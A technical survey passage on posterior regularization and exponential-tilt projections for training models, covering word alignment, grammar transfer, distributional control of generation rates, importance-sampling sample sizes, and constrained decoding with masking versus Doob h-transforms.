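A sentence of 20 words with 17 possible labels per word has 17²⁰ labelings, too many for the program to tilt one at a time. Ganchev and colleagues use a hidden Markov model, in which each label depends only on the one before it. The number of verbs is a sum over positions, so exp(−λ·f) is a product over positions, and the tilt multiplies the model's existing factor at each word by another number. The projected distribution is therefore also a hidden Markov model, and the same algorithm computes averages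 under it. More generally, the projection preserves the model's structure if the features decompose over the same parts as the model. The projection still dominates the training time, because each step of the search for λ requires a pass of inference through the model.

A hard constraint can destroy this structure. If every labeling of a three-word sentence must contain a verb and the first two words aren't verbs, the third has to be one, so the labels are no longer independent. An algorithm can handle this constraint with one extra bit of memory that records whether a verb has appeared, but other constraints are much harder. Requiring each word of a sentence to match at most one word of its translation means remembering which words are already taken. Summing over all such matchings is #P-complete, and no efficient algorithm is known for it, but a limit of one match on average is easy to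 enforce.

Bellare and colleagues used a model that divided bibliographic citations into fields such as author and title. One of their rules, that each field should appear at most once, did not decompose, so they had to estimate the projected averages by random sampling. The rules and 1,000 unlabeled citations raised accuracy from 62.2% to 74.6% when the model had five labeled citations, but only from 94.0% to 94.8% when it had 300.

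### Word alignment and grammar transfer

In word alignment, the hidden variables record which word in one language corresponds to which word in another. EM has a well-known tendency to wrongly match a rare word with four or five words of the translation. In Hansard, an English–French collection of parliamentary proceedings, 98% of the alignment links that annotators considered sure are one-to-one. Ganchev and colleagues trained on 100,000 sentence pairs from this collection and required each source word to match at most one target word on average.

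Constrained training lowered the average entropy of the model's translation probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, from 2.0–2.6 bits under EM to 0.6 bits. Precision and recall both improved, and training needed about two rounds instead of four. The model has no parameter for one-to-one matching, so it learned the preference through its ordinary translation probabilities. In a larger comparison, the constrained models beat IBM Model 4, a more complex alignment model, in 9 of 12 tests.

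Another experiment used English parses to train parsers for Bulgarian and Spanish. An English parser identified which word depends on which in each sentence, and word alignments transferred these links to the translation. Many transferred links were wrong or missing, so the constraint required only that the new parser reproduce 90% of them in expectation. The baseline filled in the missing links at random and trained on the resulting trees. With 10,000 training sentences, the share of words attached to the correct parent was as follows:

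| Parser | Language | Baseline | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | Bulgarian | 63.8% | 66.9% |
| Discriminative | Spanish | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| Generative | Bulgarian | 66.5% | 67.8% |
| Generative | Spanish | 68.2% | 69.5% |

Without any links transferred from English, the generative parser reached at most 55.4% in Bulgarian and 41.7% in Spanish. Most of its improvement therefore came from those links, which the baseline also used, and less came from treating them as a soft constraint.

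### Priors, expectation criteria and Bayesian methods

A prior encodes a preference about parameters before training, whereas posterior regularization encodes one about the labels of particular data. For example, most words can be only a few parts of speech, but a prior that favors sparse parameters in a hidden Markov model instead encourages each part of speech to produce only a few words, which is wrong for nouns. Ganchev and colleagues penalized the number of different labels that each word received across the corpus. On English, Portuguese and Bulgarian text, the resulting labels shared more information with the true ones than those from EM or a sparse prior. The sparse prior sometimes did better when the scoring allowed only one learned category per part of speech, partly because the constrained model split nouns into several categories.

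Generalized expectation criteria, which Mann and McCallum introduced in 2007, use the same kind of feature averages but have no auxiliary distribution. Training maximizes

L(θ) − σ ‖ E_{p_θ}[f(X,Y)] − b ‖

The penalty applies directly to the model's own averages, but its gradient depends on the covariance between each constraint feature and each model feature. For a sequence of n words with k possible labels, Bellare and colleagues give a training time proportional to nk³ for simple constraints and nk⁴ for constraints on neighboring labels. Alternating projections take time proportional to nk² in both cases. With the 11 labels in their test on apartment advertisements, the difference is a factor of about 11 for simple constraints and 121 for constraints on neighboring labels.

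Alternating projections, the faster method, was about as accurate as generalized expectation. In ten comparisons on document classification, alternating projections did significantly better in three and generalized expectation in two. On the advertisements, alternating projections got 61.2% of labels right, compared with 66.6% for generalized expectation. Adding a constraint that 90% of neighboring words share a label, which would have been impractical with generalized expectation, raised the accuracy of alternating projections to 68.1%.

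Regularized Bayesian inference constrains a distribution over the parameters. Ordinary Bayesian updating is equivalent to choosing the q(θ) that minimizes KL(q(θ)||prior) minus the expected log-likelihood under q. With a constraint on q, the solution becomes the I-projection of the ordinary Bayesian posterior onto the set of distributions that satisfy the constraint. The result is a distribution over models, whereas posterior regularization fits a single θ.

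Liang, Jordan and Klein (2009) took a related Bayesian approach, treating the target b as a noisy measurement of the true labels. Exact inference is intractable for almost all kinds of noise. Ganchev and colleagues show that one approximation leads to generalized expectation criteria and a further approximation leads to posterior regularization.

### When the fitted model misses the constraint

The main weakness of posterior regularization is that it constrains q but not the model. J subtracts the distance between q and the model, so training can settle on a model outside C if that model fits the data better. The user can't fix this by giving the distance more weight, because the algorithm works only for weights up to 1.

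The model may also be unable to represent q. Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to ask for confirmation before at least 90% of document deletions and at most 50% of temporary-file deletions. The two kinds of deletion are equally common, but the model can only use one confirmation rate for both. If that rate starts between 50% and 90%, the projection gives 90% for documents and 50% for temporary files, and the best single fit is 70%. Projecting and refitting again leaves the rate at 70%, so the model violates both requirements even though q satisfies them.

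A large network can easily tell the two cases apart, but it still has to generalize. Ganchev and colleagues warn that their fitted models may not satisfy the constraints exactly on new data, although they usually come close if they have enough capacity. One remedy is to project again at prediction time, which improved word alignment in every comparison. The grammar parser couldn't do this because its constraint came from English translations, which new sentences don't have.

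### A game over final answers

In current language models, the reasoning before an answer plays a role similar to that of a hidden variable. For a mathematics problem, y is the whole reasoning trace and z(y) is the final answer in it. Many traces lead to the same answer, and a developer may care only about the answers. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, start from the problem of minimizing

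R(ν_π) + β KL( π || π_ref )

where ν_π is the policy's distribution over answers and R is a convex function that measures how undesirable that distribution is. If R is zero inside a constraint set C and infinite outside it, the solution is the I-projection of π_ref onto the policies whose answers satisfy C. The difficulty is that computing ν_π exactly would require summing over every possible trace.

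Their solution uses convex duality to rewrite the problem as a game between the policy π and a target q, which is a distribution over answers:

min_π max_q [ β KL( π || π_ref ) − β E_π[ log q(z(y)) ] − Ψ(q) ]

The term Ψ(q) comes from R and doesn't involve the policy. Mohri and colleagues prove that minimizing over π in this game solves the original problem. For a fixed target, the best policy is

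π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) q(z(y)) / Z(x)

Like block rescaling, this formula multiplies all traces with the same answer by the same factor, so it preserves the mix of reasoning behind each answer.

Training again alternates between two steps. The program samples a group of traces and uses their answers to estimate the target. It then rewards each trace with log q(z(y)) and updates the policy by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each output's reward with the group average. The update minimizes KL(π||target), the opposite order from the fitting step of Ganchev and colleagues. The order changes the result when the model can't match the target. In the example with a single confirmation rate, the order used here gives 75% instead of 70%.

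### Constraints as targets

For constraints on averages, Mohri and colleagues describe the target q as the I-projection of the policy's current answers onto C. That description doesn't fit their formula for the best policy, which multiplies π_ref by q. Suppose π_ref asks for confirmation 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and C requires at least 90% (odds of 9). If q is the I-projection, the formula gives odds of 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, or 93%. The new policy already satisfies C, so the next projection leaves it unchanged, but multiplying by π_ref again raises the rate to 95%, and further rounds push it toward 100%. To get 90%, q must contain only the correction, with odds of 6.

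Mohri and colleagues' training algorithm, Safety-GRPO, avoids this problem. Its reward is −λ·c(z), the logarithm of the correction alone, where c contains the features to limit, such as toxicity. Like Lagrangian methods, the algorithm raises λ whenever the average of these features is too high. They report no experiments with it.

When the available models form a limited set, Π, there are two ways to project onto a constraint set, C. Direct projection finds the policy in both Π and C that is closest to π_ref. Two-step projection first finds the distribution in C closest to π_ref, whether or not a model can represent it, and then finds the policy in both Π and C that is closest to that distribution. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) proved in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* that the two methods give the same result for KL divergence and several other measures when the constraint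 is that a model treat a question and its paraphrase alike. For KL divergence, this follows from the Pythagorean identity. For every policy in C, the divergences from π_ref and from the intermediate projection differ by the same constant, so both rank these policies in the same order.

The equivalence is weaker in practice. For the second step, the 2026 paper suggests supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given outputs. This is an M-projection, and it can leave the fitted policy outside C. The theory also assumes that Π is convex, but the set of policies a neural network can represent generally isn't. When the theory's assumptions do hold, the Pythagorean inequality guarantees that the projection moves the model closer to any ideal policy that satisfies the constraint.

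### Results of the game

In their main experiments, Mohri and colleagues train models to give the same answers to a question and its paraphrase, without access to the correct answers. The ideal target is the normalized geometric mean of the two answer distributions. Ganchev and colleagues had derived the same formula for two classifiers that must agree. Because the geometric mean is hard to estimate from samples, Mohri and colleagues use simpler rewards instead. Coherence-GRPO pools the answers to both versions and gives a reward of 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other. Pairwise-GRPO rewards each output for its average similarity to the rest of the pool.

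They trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each and tested them on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA (factual questions). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, which for TriviaQA means exact matches.

| Test | Model | Before training | Coherence-GRPO | Pairwise-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1 | 80.4 | 79.6 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 66.2 | 69.4 | 72.7 |
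| GSM8K | Phi-3-mini | 73.7 | 81.5 | 82.9 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 32.9 | 35.3 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 39.1 | 40.3 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA | Phi-3-mini | 32.0 | 32.0 | 45.5 |

The gains in mathematics are substantial, but they provide little evidence about the projection itself. The only baseline is the untrained model, so it isn't clear how much a majority vote on the original questions alone would have achieved. The table reports accuracy but not whether the models became more consistent across paraphrases. On TriviaQA, Coherence-GRPO barely helped, possibly because an exact vote counts differently worded answers as different even when they mean the same thing.

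A synthetic test had 10,000 traces leading to 10 answers, with large random differences in difficulty between rounds. The game method reached 100% accuracy, compared with about 80% for a standard method that compared rewards with a running average. GRPO removes the effect of these differences by comparing rewards within each group, so the test mainly shows an advantage of GRPO.

### Distilling a projected target

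Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a probability for each token. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that training on the first 30% of each response works about as well as training on all of it, while training on the last 30% teaches the student almost nothing. The paper attributes this to the student's early mistakes, which lead to text on which the teacher is less reliable.

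To decide which tokens deserve more weight, the paper considers the distribution closest to the teacher within a fixed divergence ρ of the student π_θ. This is an I-projection of the teacher π_T onto a KL ball around the student:

q(y) = π_θ(y)^(1−α) π_T(y)^α / Z

The exponent α is between 0 and 1 and depends on ρ. A response gets less weight in q if the teacher assigns it a much lower probability than the student does. The same applies to the opening part of a response, so later tokens tend to count less as the text moves away from what the teacher would generate.

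However, the exact weights did worse than ordinary distillation on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 42.1% accuracy compared with 43.3%. Calculating the weights for a long response means multiplying hundreds of probability ratios, which makes them unstable. The final method uses a smoother weight that falls as disagreement between the models accumulates, and it reached 48.9%. In the main experiments, it raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average over five mathematics and coding tests from 55.3 to 57.1. These results support giving early tokens more weight, but not using the exact projection formula.

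*What Should SFT Learn?* (Gu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies a projection to each token in supervised fine-tuning. The method gives each token of an example answer a score c from 0 to 1, based on how much easier the task description makes it to predict. The target distribution at that position maximizes expected reward minus β times the divergence from the current model, where the example token has reward c and all other tokens have reward 0. This target is an exponential tilt of the current model that multiplies the example token's probability by exp(c/β) and then renormalizes.

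If the model gives the example token a probability of 0.2 and c is 0.5, their default of β = 0.3 raises the target probability to 0.57. Training on this target has exactly the same gradient as ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the token's loss multiplied by

w = p(e^(c/β) − 1) / ( 1 + p(e^(c/β) − 1) )

where p is the token's current probability. Here w is 0.46. The normalizer is explicit because only one token receives a reward, so this projection needs neither sampling nor a search for a multiplier.

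On six mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 38.5% accuracy, compared with 19.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 36.4% for the best competing method. Gu and colleagues also tested the method on a smaller model with parts removed. The full method scored 31.5%, compared with 28.4% without the divergence term and 21.9% without the information score, so the choice of which tokens to reward mattered more than the projection.

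## Training a model to produce outputs at required frequencies

A required frequency is harder to handle than the token-level target of Gu and colleagues because it describes whole outputs. If half of a model's biographies must be about women, the developer knows the form of the projected policy,

p(y) = π_ref(y) exp( λ·f(y) ) / Z

but still has to estimate λ from samples and then train a network to generate text in these proportions. Khalifa and colleagues did this with GPT-2 in 2020. Smith and colleagues later worked with larger models and many more simultaneous constraints.

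### Estimating the multipliers

The developer first draws N outputs y₁, …, y_N from the reference policy and records their features. These samples show how often each feature occurs under π_ref, but the developer needs to know how often it would occur under p. Importance sampling answers this by giving each sample a weight, w_j = exp(λ·f(y_j)), and averaging:

average of f under p ≈ Σ_j w_j f(y_j) / Σ_j w_j

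The exact weight, p(y_j)/π_ref(y_j), includes the unknown Z. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels Z, and the resulting estimate is called self-normalized. One batch of samples is enough to try every value of λ because only the weights depend on λ.

Suppose 74 of 1,000 sampled biographies are about women. With λ = 2.53, each of the 74 has a weight of 12.5 and each of the other 926 has a weight of 1. The two groups have almost the same total weight, so the estimated share of women is 50%.

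Khalifa and colleagues adjust λ by gradient descent until the squared distance between the estimated averages and their targets is below 0.01. Smith and colleagues instead maximize

Σ_i λ_i α_i − log( (1/N) Σ_j exp( λ·f(y_j) ) )

This is the concave function from the section on the nearest distribution, with a sample average in place of Z, so both searches are for the same λ.

For a single yes-or-no behavior, the log-odds formula gives the estimate of λ directly from the measured rate. Smith and colleagues show that the variance of this estimate is about 1/(N q(1−q)), where q is the true rate and N is the number of samples. With q = 7.4% and 1,000 samples, the standard error of λ is 0.12, and an error of that size shifts the resulting rate by about 3 percentage points when the target is 50%. With q = 0.1% and the same number of samples, the standard error is about 1, and 37% of batches would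 contain no example of the behavior, in which case the formula gives no finite λ.

With several features, too, a set of targets may be attainable for the model but not by reweighting the batch.

### How many samples the estimate needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that about exp(KL(p||π_ref)) samples from π_ref are necessary and sufficient to estimate averages under p by importance sampling, provided that log(p/π_ref) is usually close to its average under p.

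*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) explains the lower limit. The weights on N samples diverge most from equal weights when one sample has all the weight, and that divergence is log N. A batch of N samples therefore can't represent a shift of more than log N nats.

With far fewer samples, the estimate can be badly wrong without looking uncertain. Chatterjee and Diaconis show this for the self-normalized version by constructing a feature that marks outputs with a comparatively low ratio p/π_ref. A small batch will very likely contain only such outputs, which makes the feature's estimated average exactly 1, although its true average under p may be close to 0. They also warn against using the sample variance to judge whether the estimate has converged. For instance, if a batch contains no example of a rare behavior, all its weights are equal, so their variance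 is zero and gives no sign of a problem.

For a hard constraint, exp(KL) is one divided by the original probability of compliance. If every GPT-2 text must contain the word "amusing", exp(KL) is about 17,000, which is the average number of samples needed to see the word once. Raising the share of biographies about women from 7.4% to 50% requires a KL divergence of only 0.65 nats, so exp(KL) is about 1.9 and any reasonable batch is large enough.

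The rule can underestimate the number of samples needed when the ratio p/π_ref varies widely. Raising an event from 0.1% to 80% takes 5.03 nats, so the rule gives exp(5.03), or about 150 samples. But 150 samples have only a 14% chance of including the event. The χ² divergence, which is the average of p/π_ref under p minus one, is a better guide here. Sanz-Alonso recommends a sample size on the order of χ² when χ² is finite, and in this example χ² is about 640. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that exp(KL) is never more than χ² + 1 but can be much smaller.

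Dividing N by χ² + 1 gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative. In the same example, 10,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 16.

Costs multiply when a developer constrains many independent features at once, because their divergences add up. Suppose each feature occurs in half of the outputs and has a target of 80%:

| Features | Divergence in nats | exp(KL) | χ² + 1 |
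|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 7 | 22 |
| 30 | 5.8 | 320 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 19.3 | 235 million | 23 trillion |

### Generation with Distributional Control

Once λ is known, Khalifa and colleagues train a policy π_θ to imitate the target p by minimizing KL(p||π_θ), so the result is an M-projection of p onto the policies the network can represent. They call the whole procedure Generation with Distributional Control.

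If the developer had samples from p, this would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Instead, the program draws each output y from another distribution, s, and changes the network's parameters in proportion to

( P(y) / s(y) ) ∇ log π_θ(y), where P(y) = π_ref(y) exp( λ·f(y) )

This method is a distributional policy gradient. The gradient ∇ log π_θ(y) is the direction that makes y more likely, and the ratio corrects for sampling from s instead of p. The formula omits Z, which only changes the step size.

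At first, s is the reference policy. Whenever the trained policy appears closer to p than s is, the program replaces s with a copy of the trained policy. Updating s matters most for rare features. About one GPT-2 text in 10,000 contains the word "Vampire", so if the word is required and s never changes, nearly every sample has a weight of zero. A partly trained policy produces the word more often, so it supplies more useful samples. In tests with "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", updating s made training converge faster, and the advantage was greater for rarer words.

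REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method for maximizing reward, uses a similar step with a different weight. It samples from the current policy and multiplies ∇ log π_θ(y) by the reward. An output that already occurs too often still gets the same reward, so nothing prevents its frequency from rising until it dominates. The distributional gradient instead uses a weight with s(y) in the denominator. If s is the current policy and an output occurs at twice its target frequency, each occurrence has half the weight it would have at the target frequency, which cancels the excess.

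Khalifa and colleagues compared the methods in 17 experiments that required a word, a topic or a classifier label in every text. Standard training with a reward and a KL penalty met the requirement slightly more often than their method did, but it produced less diverse texts and was much less stable. With a KL penalty of any strength, the ideal policy for that objective still gives some probability to texts that violate the requirement.

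Their biography experiments tested rate constraints, with these results:

| Experiment | Feature | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Four professions | Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| | Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| Gender among artists | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.6% |
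| | Art | 11.4% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Gender among scientists | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |

The method brought the two reductions close to their targets, but every increase fell short. In log-odds, the increases in the first two experiments covered similar shares of the distance to their targets (78% for women, 78% for art and 74% for science). The shortfall looks larger for science in percentage points because science started much further from its target.

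Part of the shortfall might come from λ. A squared distance of 0.01 allows a single average to miss its target by 10 percentage points, so the search for λ could have stopped when the estimated share of biographies about women was 40%.

### The relax and reward losses

Smith and colleagues offer two ways to train toward the target. Both require only that the developer can sample from the model, compute each sample's probability and differentiate its logarithm. The feature can be the output of any program or classifier.

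The reward loss uses the estimated λ and minimizes KL(π||p), the opposite order from Khalifa and colleagues. Up to a constant, it equals

KL( π || π_ref ) − E_π[ λ·f(y) ]

This is the standard fine-tuning objective with λ·f(y) as the reward and a KL penalty of 1 per nat. Once λ is known, a developer can therefore set a frequency using an existing program for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

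The relax loss skips the estimate of λ and penalizes the missed target directly:

‖ E_π[f(y)] − α ‖² + β KL( π || π_ref )

α is the list of targets, and β is the amount of squared error that counts the same as one nat of divergence. The program estimates the averages from a batch of outputs. Noise in these estimates inflates the squared error on average, so the program subtracts an estimate of that inflation.

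If the network could represent every distribution, the minimum of the relax loss would also be an exponential tilt, with

λ = (2/β) ( α − E_π[f(y)] )

The average therefore misses its target by βλ/2. For the biographies about women, β = 0.1 would give 39.5% instead of 50%, and β = 0.01 would give 48.8%. In theory, the developer can make the gap as small as desired by lowering β, but in practice a small β only weakly penalizes moving away from the reference policy.

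The same formula applies during training. The current gap times 2/β acts as the multiplier, so a model further from its target gets a stronger push. The reward loss keeps its initial λ throughout, even if the trained model settles at the wrong rate.

Smith and colleagues recommend trying the reward loss first, because the relax loss requires a search over β. A developer may have to train several models with different values of β to find one with an acceptable balance between its error on the target frequencies and its divergence from the original model.

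### Rare events and many constraints

Smith and colleagues first tested both losses on small diffusion models, which turn random noise into a sample over many steps. The samples fell into two clusters, and the team could calculate the ideal answer exactly.

One test aimed to halve the probability of a rare cluster, using batches of 100 samples. Both losses cut the error by 80–90% when the cluster's original probability was 1 in 100, but only by about half when it was 1 in 1,000. In the second case, at least nine in ten batches were expected to contain no samples from the cluster, and so gave no direct information about it.

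This test was difficult because the model rarely produced the behavior, so there were few examples to train on. The size of the change had little to do with it, since halving the probability of a 1-in-1,000 event requires a divergence of only 0.00015 nats.

Another test tried to raise the rare cluster's probability to 80%. Both losses succeeded for original probabilities down to about 1 in 1,000, where the change required about 5 nats. Below that, the reward loss did not change the model. The relax loss brought the model close to the ideal distribution if the random seed happened to give training enough rare samples, and otherwise did not change it either.

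Smith and colleagues then raised many independent features from 50% to 80%, the case in the table above. The relax loss removed most of the error with as many as 1,000 features, although the excess divergence over the ideal solution grew with the number of features. The reward loss worked well with fewer than 10 features. With more than 30, the estimate of λ usually didn't exist, even with 100,000 samples.

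The effective sample size helps explain that limit. With 30 features, 100,000 samples are equivalent to only about 10 equally weighted ones, too few to determine 30 multipliers. Any reweighting that brings every feature to 80% must use samples with at least 24 of the 30 features, and only about 70 of the 100,000 would have that many.

The relax loss avoids this problem by drawing new samples as the model changes. Each step needs information only about the current policy, so the method doesn't rely on samples from the original model to describe the distant target. The relax loss also did better than the reward loss when Smith and colleagues supplied the exact λ, so poor estimates of λ can't fully explain the difference in performance.

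### Children's stories and held-out professions

The language-model experiment used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google. When asked for a children's story beginning "Once upon a time there was a lawyer", the model made the lawyer female 18% of the time, while 41% of American attorneys were women in 2024. Asking the model to choose male and female characters with equal probability reduced the imbalance across professions but did not remove it.

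Smith and colleagues chose eight professions and required male and female characters to be equally common in each. A simple program inferred the gender of each story's main character from pronouns, titles and first names, scoring +1 for female, −1 for male and 0 for unclear. The target average was zero for each profession. Training changed only about 110 million added parameters and took 200 steps and six hours on one H100 graphics processor.

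Imbalance here is the difference between the numbers of male and female characters divided by their sum, averaged over the professions. The relax loss reduced it by up to 94%. The method of Khalifa and colleagues, retrained on the same model, reduced it by about 81%, and the reward loss reduced it slightly more at the same distance from the original model. The relax loss moved the model further, but even with the weakest penalty, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions was below 1.7 nats for a story of up to 200 tokens. Example stories showed no loss of quality.

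They also tested six professions that were not part of the training. Four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced.

The projection itself would have changed none of the six. It minimizes divergence on each prompt separately, so a prompt without a constraint keeps its original distribution. Both the improvements and the deteriorations came from the network's generalization. The KL penalty didn't prevent them because training applied it only to stories about the eight chosen professions. A developer could include other prompts in the penalty to keep them as they were, but would have to measure them to get them balanced.

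### Side effects in protein and image models

Two protein models, Genie2 and ESM3-open, produced too few structures with beta strands, one of the common shapes in natural proteins. Smith and colleagues used 99 constraints to bring the mix of shapes closer to that of natural proteins. The relax loss reduced the distance from the natural mix by a factor of nearly five for Genie2 and about two for ESM3-open. The reward loss could handle only 15 of the constraints and produced smaller improvements.

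Both models also produced more design failures, meaning structures that no tested amino-acid sequence was predicted to fold into. Genie2's failure rate was 14% after training with the relax loss. Adding more randomness to the original Genie2 also made its structures more diverse, but raised the failure rate to 74%.

The image model TarFlow showed a clearer departure from the ideal projection. Its pictures of wild animals included many lions but few foxes or wolves, and the target was an equal share for six kinds of animal:

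| Animal | Before | Target | After relax loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 35.9% | 16.7% | 22.5% |
| Tiger | 12.6% | 16.7% | 8.5% |
| Wolf | 4.0% | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| Fox | 2.6% | 16.7% | 15.7% |
| Leopard | 27.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Cheetah | 17.5% | 16.7% | 10.9% |
| None of these | 0.3% | 0% | 8.3% |

Most shares moved toward the target, but tigers became rarer when they should have become more common. Some pictures blended several animals, and others showed dogs or cats, which didn't belong in the category. The reward loss avoided these problems only because it barely changed the model.

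The constraints covered the first five animals and left the remaining sixth of the pictures to cheetahs and anything else. The exact I-projection would have kept the original proportions within that sixth, so pictures with none of the six animals would have made up about 0.3% of the total. Their share rose to 8.3% because fine-tuning did not reach the nearest distribution, not because the constraints required it.

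### Why the trained model misses a known target

When the target is a known formula, the remaining error must come from λ, the training objective or the network. The objective matters because a large error in a rate can add very little divergence. Suppose a policy writes about women 36.7% of the time instead of 50% but is otherwise identical to the target. KL(π||p) is then 0.036 nats, and the reverse divergence is 0.037. Closing the gap would barely improve the reward loss or the loss that Khalifa and colleagues use, and would make either loss worse if it also made the rest of the text diverge by an extra 0.04 nats.

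The relax loss weights the rate much more heavily. With β = 0.01, missing the target by 13.3 points adds as much to the loss as 1.8 nats of divergence. This is probably why the relax loss usually meets constraints more closely but moves the model further from the reference policy.

A fine-tuned model can miss the required frequency even when no multipliers or importance weights have to be estimated. Khalifa and colleagues generated a million texts with GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing". These were exact samples from the I-projection of GPT-2 under the constraint that every text contain the word. They used 500 for validation and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the rest. When the model best predicted the validation texts, only 56% of its outputs contained the word. Further training raised that share, but by then the model was overfitting.

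A larger set of examples might have reduced the problem, but some constraints would be hard for any network to learn. As an extreme case, Khalifa and colleagues describe a rule that accepts a sentence only if its hash, an apparently random number computed from the sentence, falls in a given half of the possible values. The projection has an explicit formula and diverges from the original model by only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But to match it, a model that writes one word at a time would have to choose its early words without any recognizable sign of whether the finished sentence will pass.

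## From a formula over whole outputs to step-by-step choices

The hash rule is an extreme case of a common difficulty. To sample directly from a projection, a language model needs next-token probabilities for every possible beginning of an output. The formula over complete outputs determines these probabilities, but calculating them requires knowing how likely each beginning is to lead to an acceptable complete output.

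### The exact rule for a hard constraint

Let u be the text so far, and let h(u) be the chance that the reference policy, continuing from u, produces an acceptable output. For the empty text, ∅, this is the overall probability of compliance. The projection is the reference policy conditioned on compliance, so it divides the probability of every acceptable output by h(∅). Adding up the projected probabilities of all outputs that begin with u gives

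p(u) = π_ref(u) h(u) / h(∅)

The probability that token a comes next is p(ua)/p(u), which simplifies to

p(a|u) = π_ref(a|u) · h(ua) / h(u)

The rule multiplies the reference policy's probability of each next token a by h(ua)/h(u), the chance of eventually complying after the token divided by the chance before it. The new probabilities already add up to one, because h(u) is the average of h(ua) over the reference policy's next token. Mathematicians call this reweighting a Doob h-transform. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, call h(ua) the future validity of a.

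Suppose the first token is A or B, with probability 0.5 each, and a forbidden token follows A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Then h(A) = 0.1, h(B) = 0.9 and h(∅) = 0.5. Under the projection, A has probability 0.5 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.1, and the projection's divergence from the reference policy is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats.

A simpler way to enforce the ban is masking. Whenever the forbidden token could come next, the program sets its probability to zero and rescales the others. This has no effect on the first token, so the masked policy still chooses A half the time. Its divergence is

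0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) ≈ 1.151 + 0.053 = 1.20 nats

| Policy | Chooses A | Produces the forbidden token | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Masked | 50% | 0% | 1.20 |
| Projection | 10% | 0% | 0.69 |

By the Pythagorean identity, the extra 0.51 nats is the masked policy's divergence from the projection.

For a coding agent, A might be a plan to clear out the project folder, and the forbidden token might begin a delete command that the user hasn't confirmed. Masking blocks the command but lets the agent start on the plan as often as before, whereas the projection makes the agent choose the plan less often. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of banning the word "malaria". The projection lowers the probability of openings about mosquitoes spreading disease, while masking changes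 nothing until "malaria" is the natural next word, then substitutes another.

### How much masking distorts

Masking is a standard way to make a model produce valid code or data. Nie and colleagues prove that masking matches the projection at a given step only if every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid output. This condition roughly holds for loose formats, but not for formats with nested structure.

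They measured the difference by total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With the model Qwen3-8B and strings of balanced brackets up to 16 symbols long, the distance between the masked policy and the projection was 0.996, so the two barely overlapped. On its own, the model wrote such strings with a probability of about one in ten million. On small sets of valid JSON (a common data format), the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

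In a toy model of the bracket task, masking produced strings with an average length of 5.85, compared with 2.77 under the projection, and with more deeply nested brackets. An opening bracket is usually allowed, but it must be closed later, and masking does not account for this. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a case where a model assigns equal probability to 17 valid strings. Each should have a probability of 1/17, but masking makes some more likely than others.

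Requiring a word causes a similar problem. A program can force a text to include "good" by not letting the text end until the word appears. Kim and colleagues point out that this does little to make the model use the word early, so the texts tend to run too long.

### Rates, rewards and estimates of the future

The same rule works for any tilt. Give each complete output a weight, such as exp(λ·f(y)) for a rate constraint or exp(r/β) for a reward, and let V(u) be the average weight when the reference policy continues from u. Then, as Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, write it,

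p(a|u) = π_ref(a|u) · V(ua) / V(u)

With a hard constraint, the weights are 1 and 0, so V is h. With a rate constraint on a yes-or-no behavior, the weights are e^λ and 1, so

V(u) = 1 + (e^λ − 1) h_A(u)

where h_A(u) is the chance that the output will show the behavior. In the biography example, e^λ was 12.5 and 7.4% of the original biographies were about women, so V starts at 1.85. An opening that leads to a biography of a woman 20% of the time has a V of 3.3, and the projection makes it 1.8 times as likely. An opening that does so only 2% of the time becomes about a third less likely.

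*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that this conversion works for every distribution over outputs of limited length and can be reversed. The calculation starts from complete outputs and works backward through every possible beginning. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and outputs of 30 tokens, it has to add up about 10¹⁵⁰ outputs.

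Some constraints allow shortcuts. If a text must start with a given phrase, the program can supply the phrase and let the model continue. Kim and colleagues note that exact solutions also exist for n-gram models, which choose each word by looking only at the last few, because the calculation can combine all texts that end in the same words. A neural model's probabilities depend on the whole text so far, so its texts can't be combined this way. Nie and colleagues prove that, even if the model ignores context when choosing words, computing h exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, the kind of rules that describe most programming languages.

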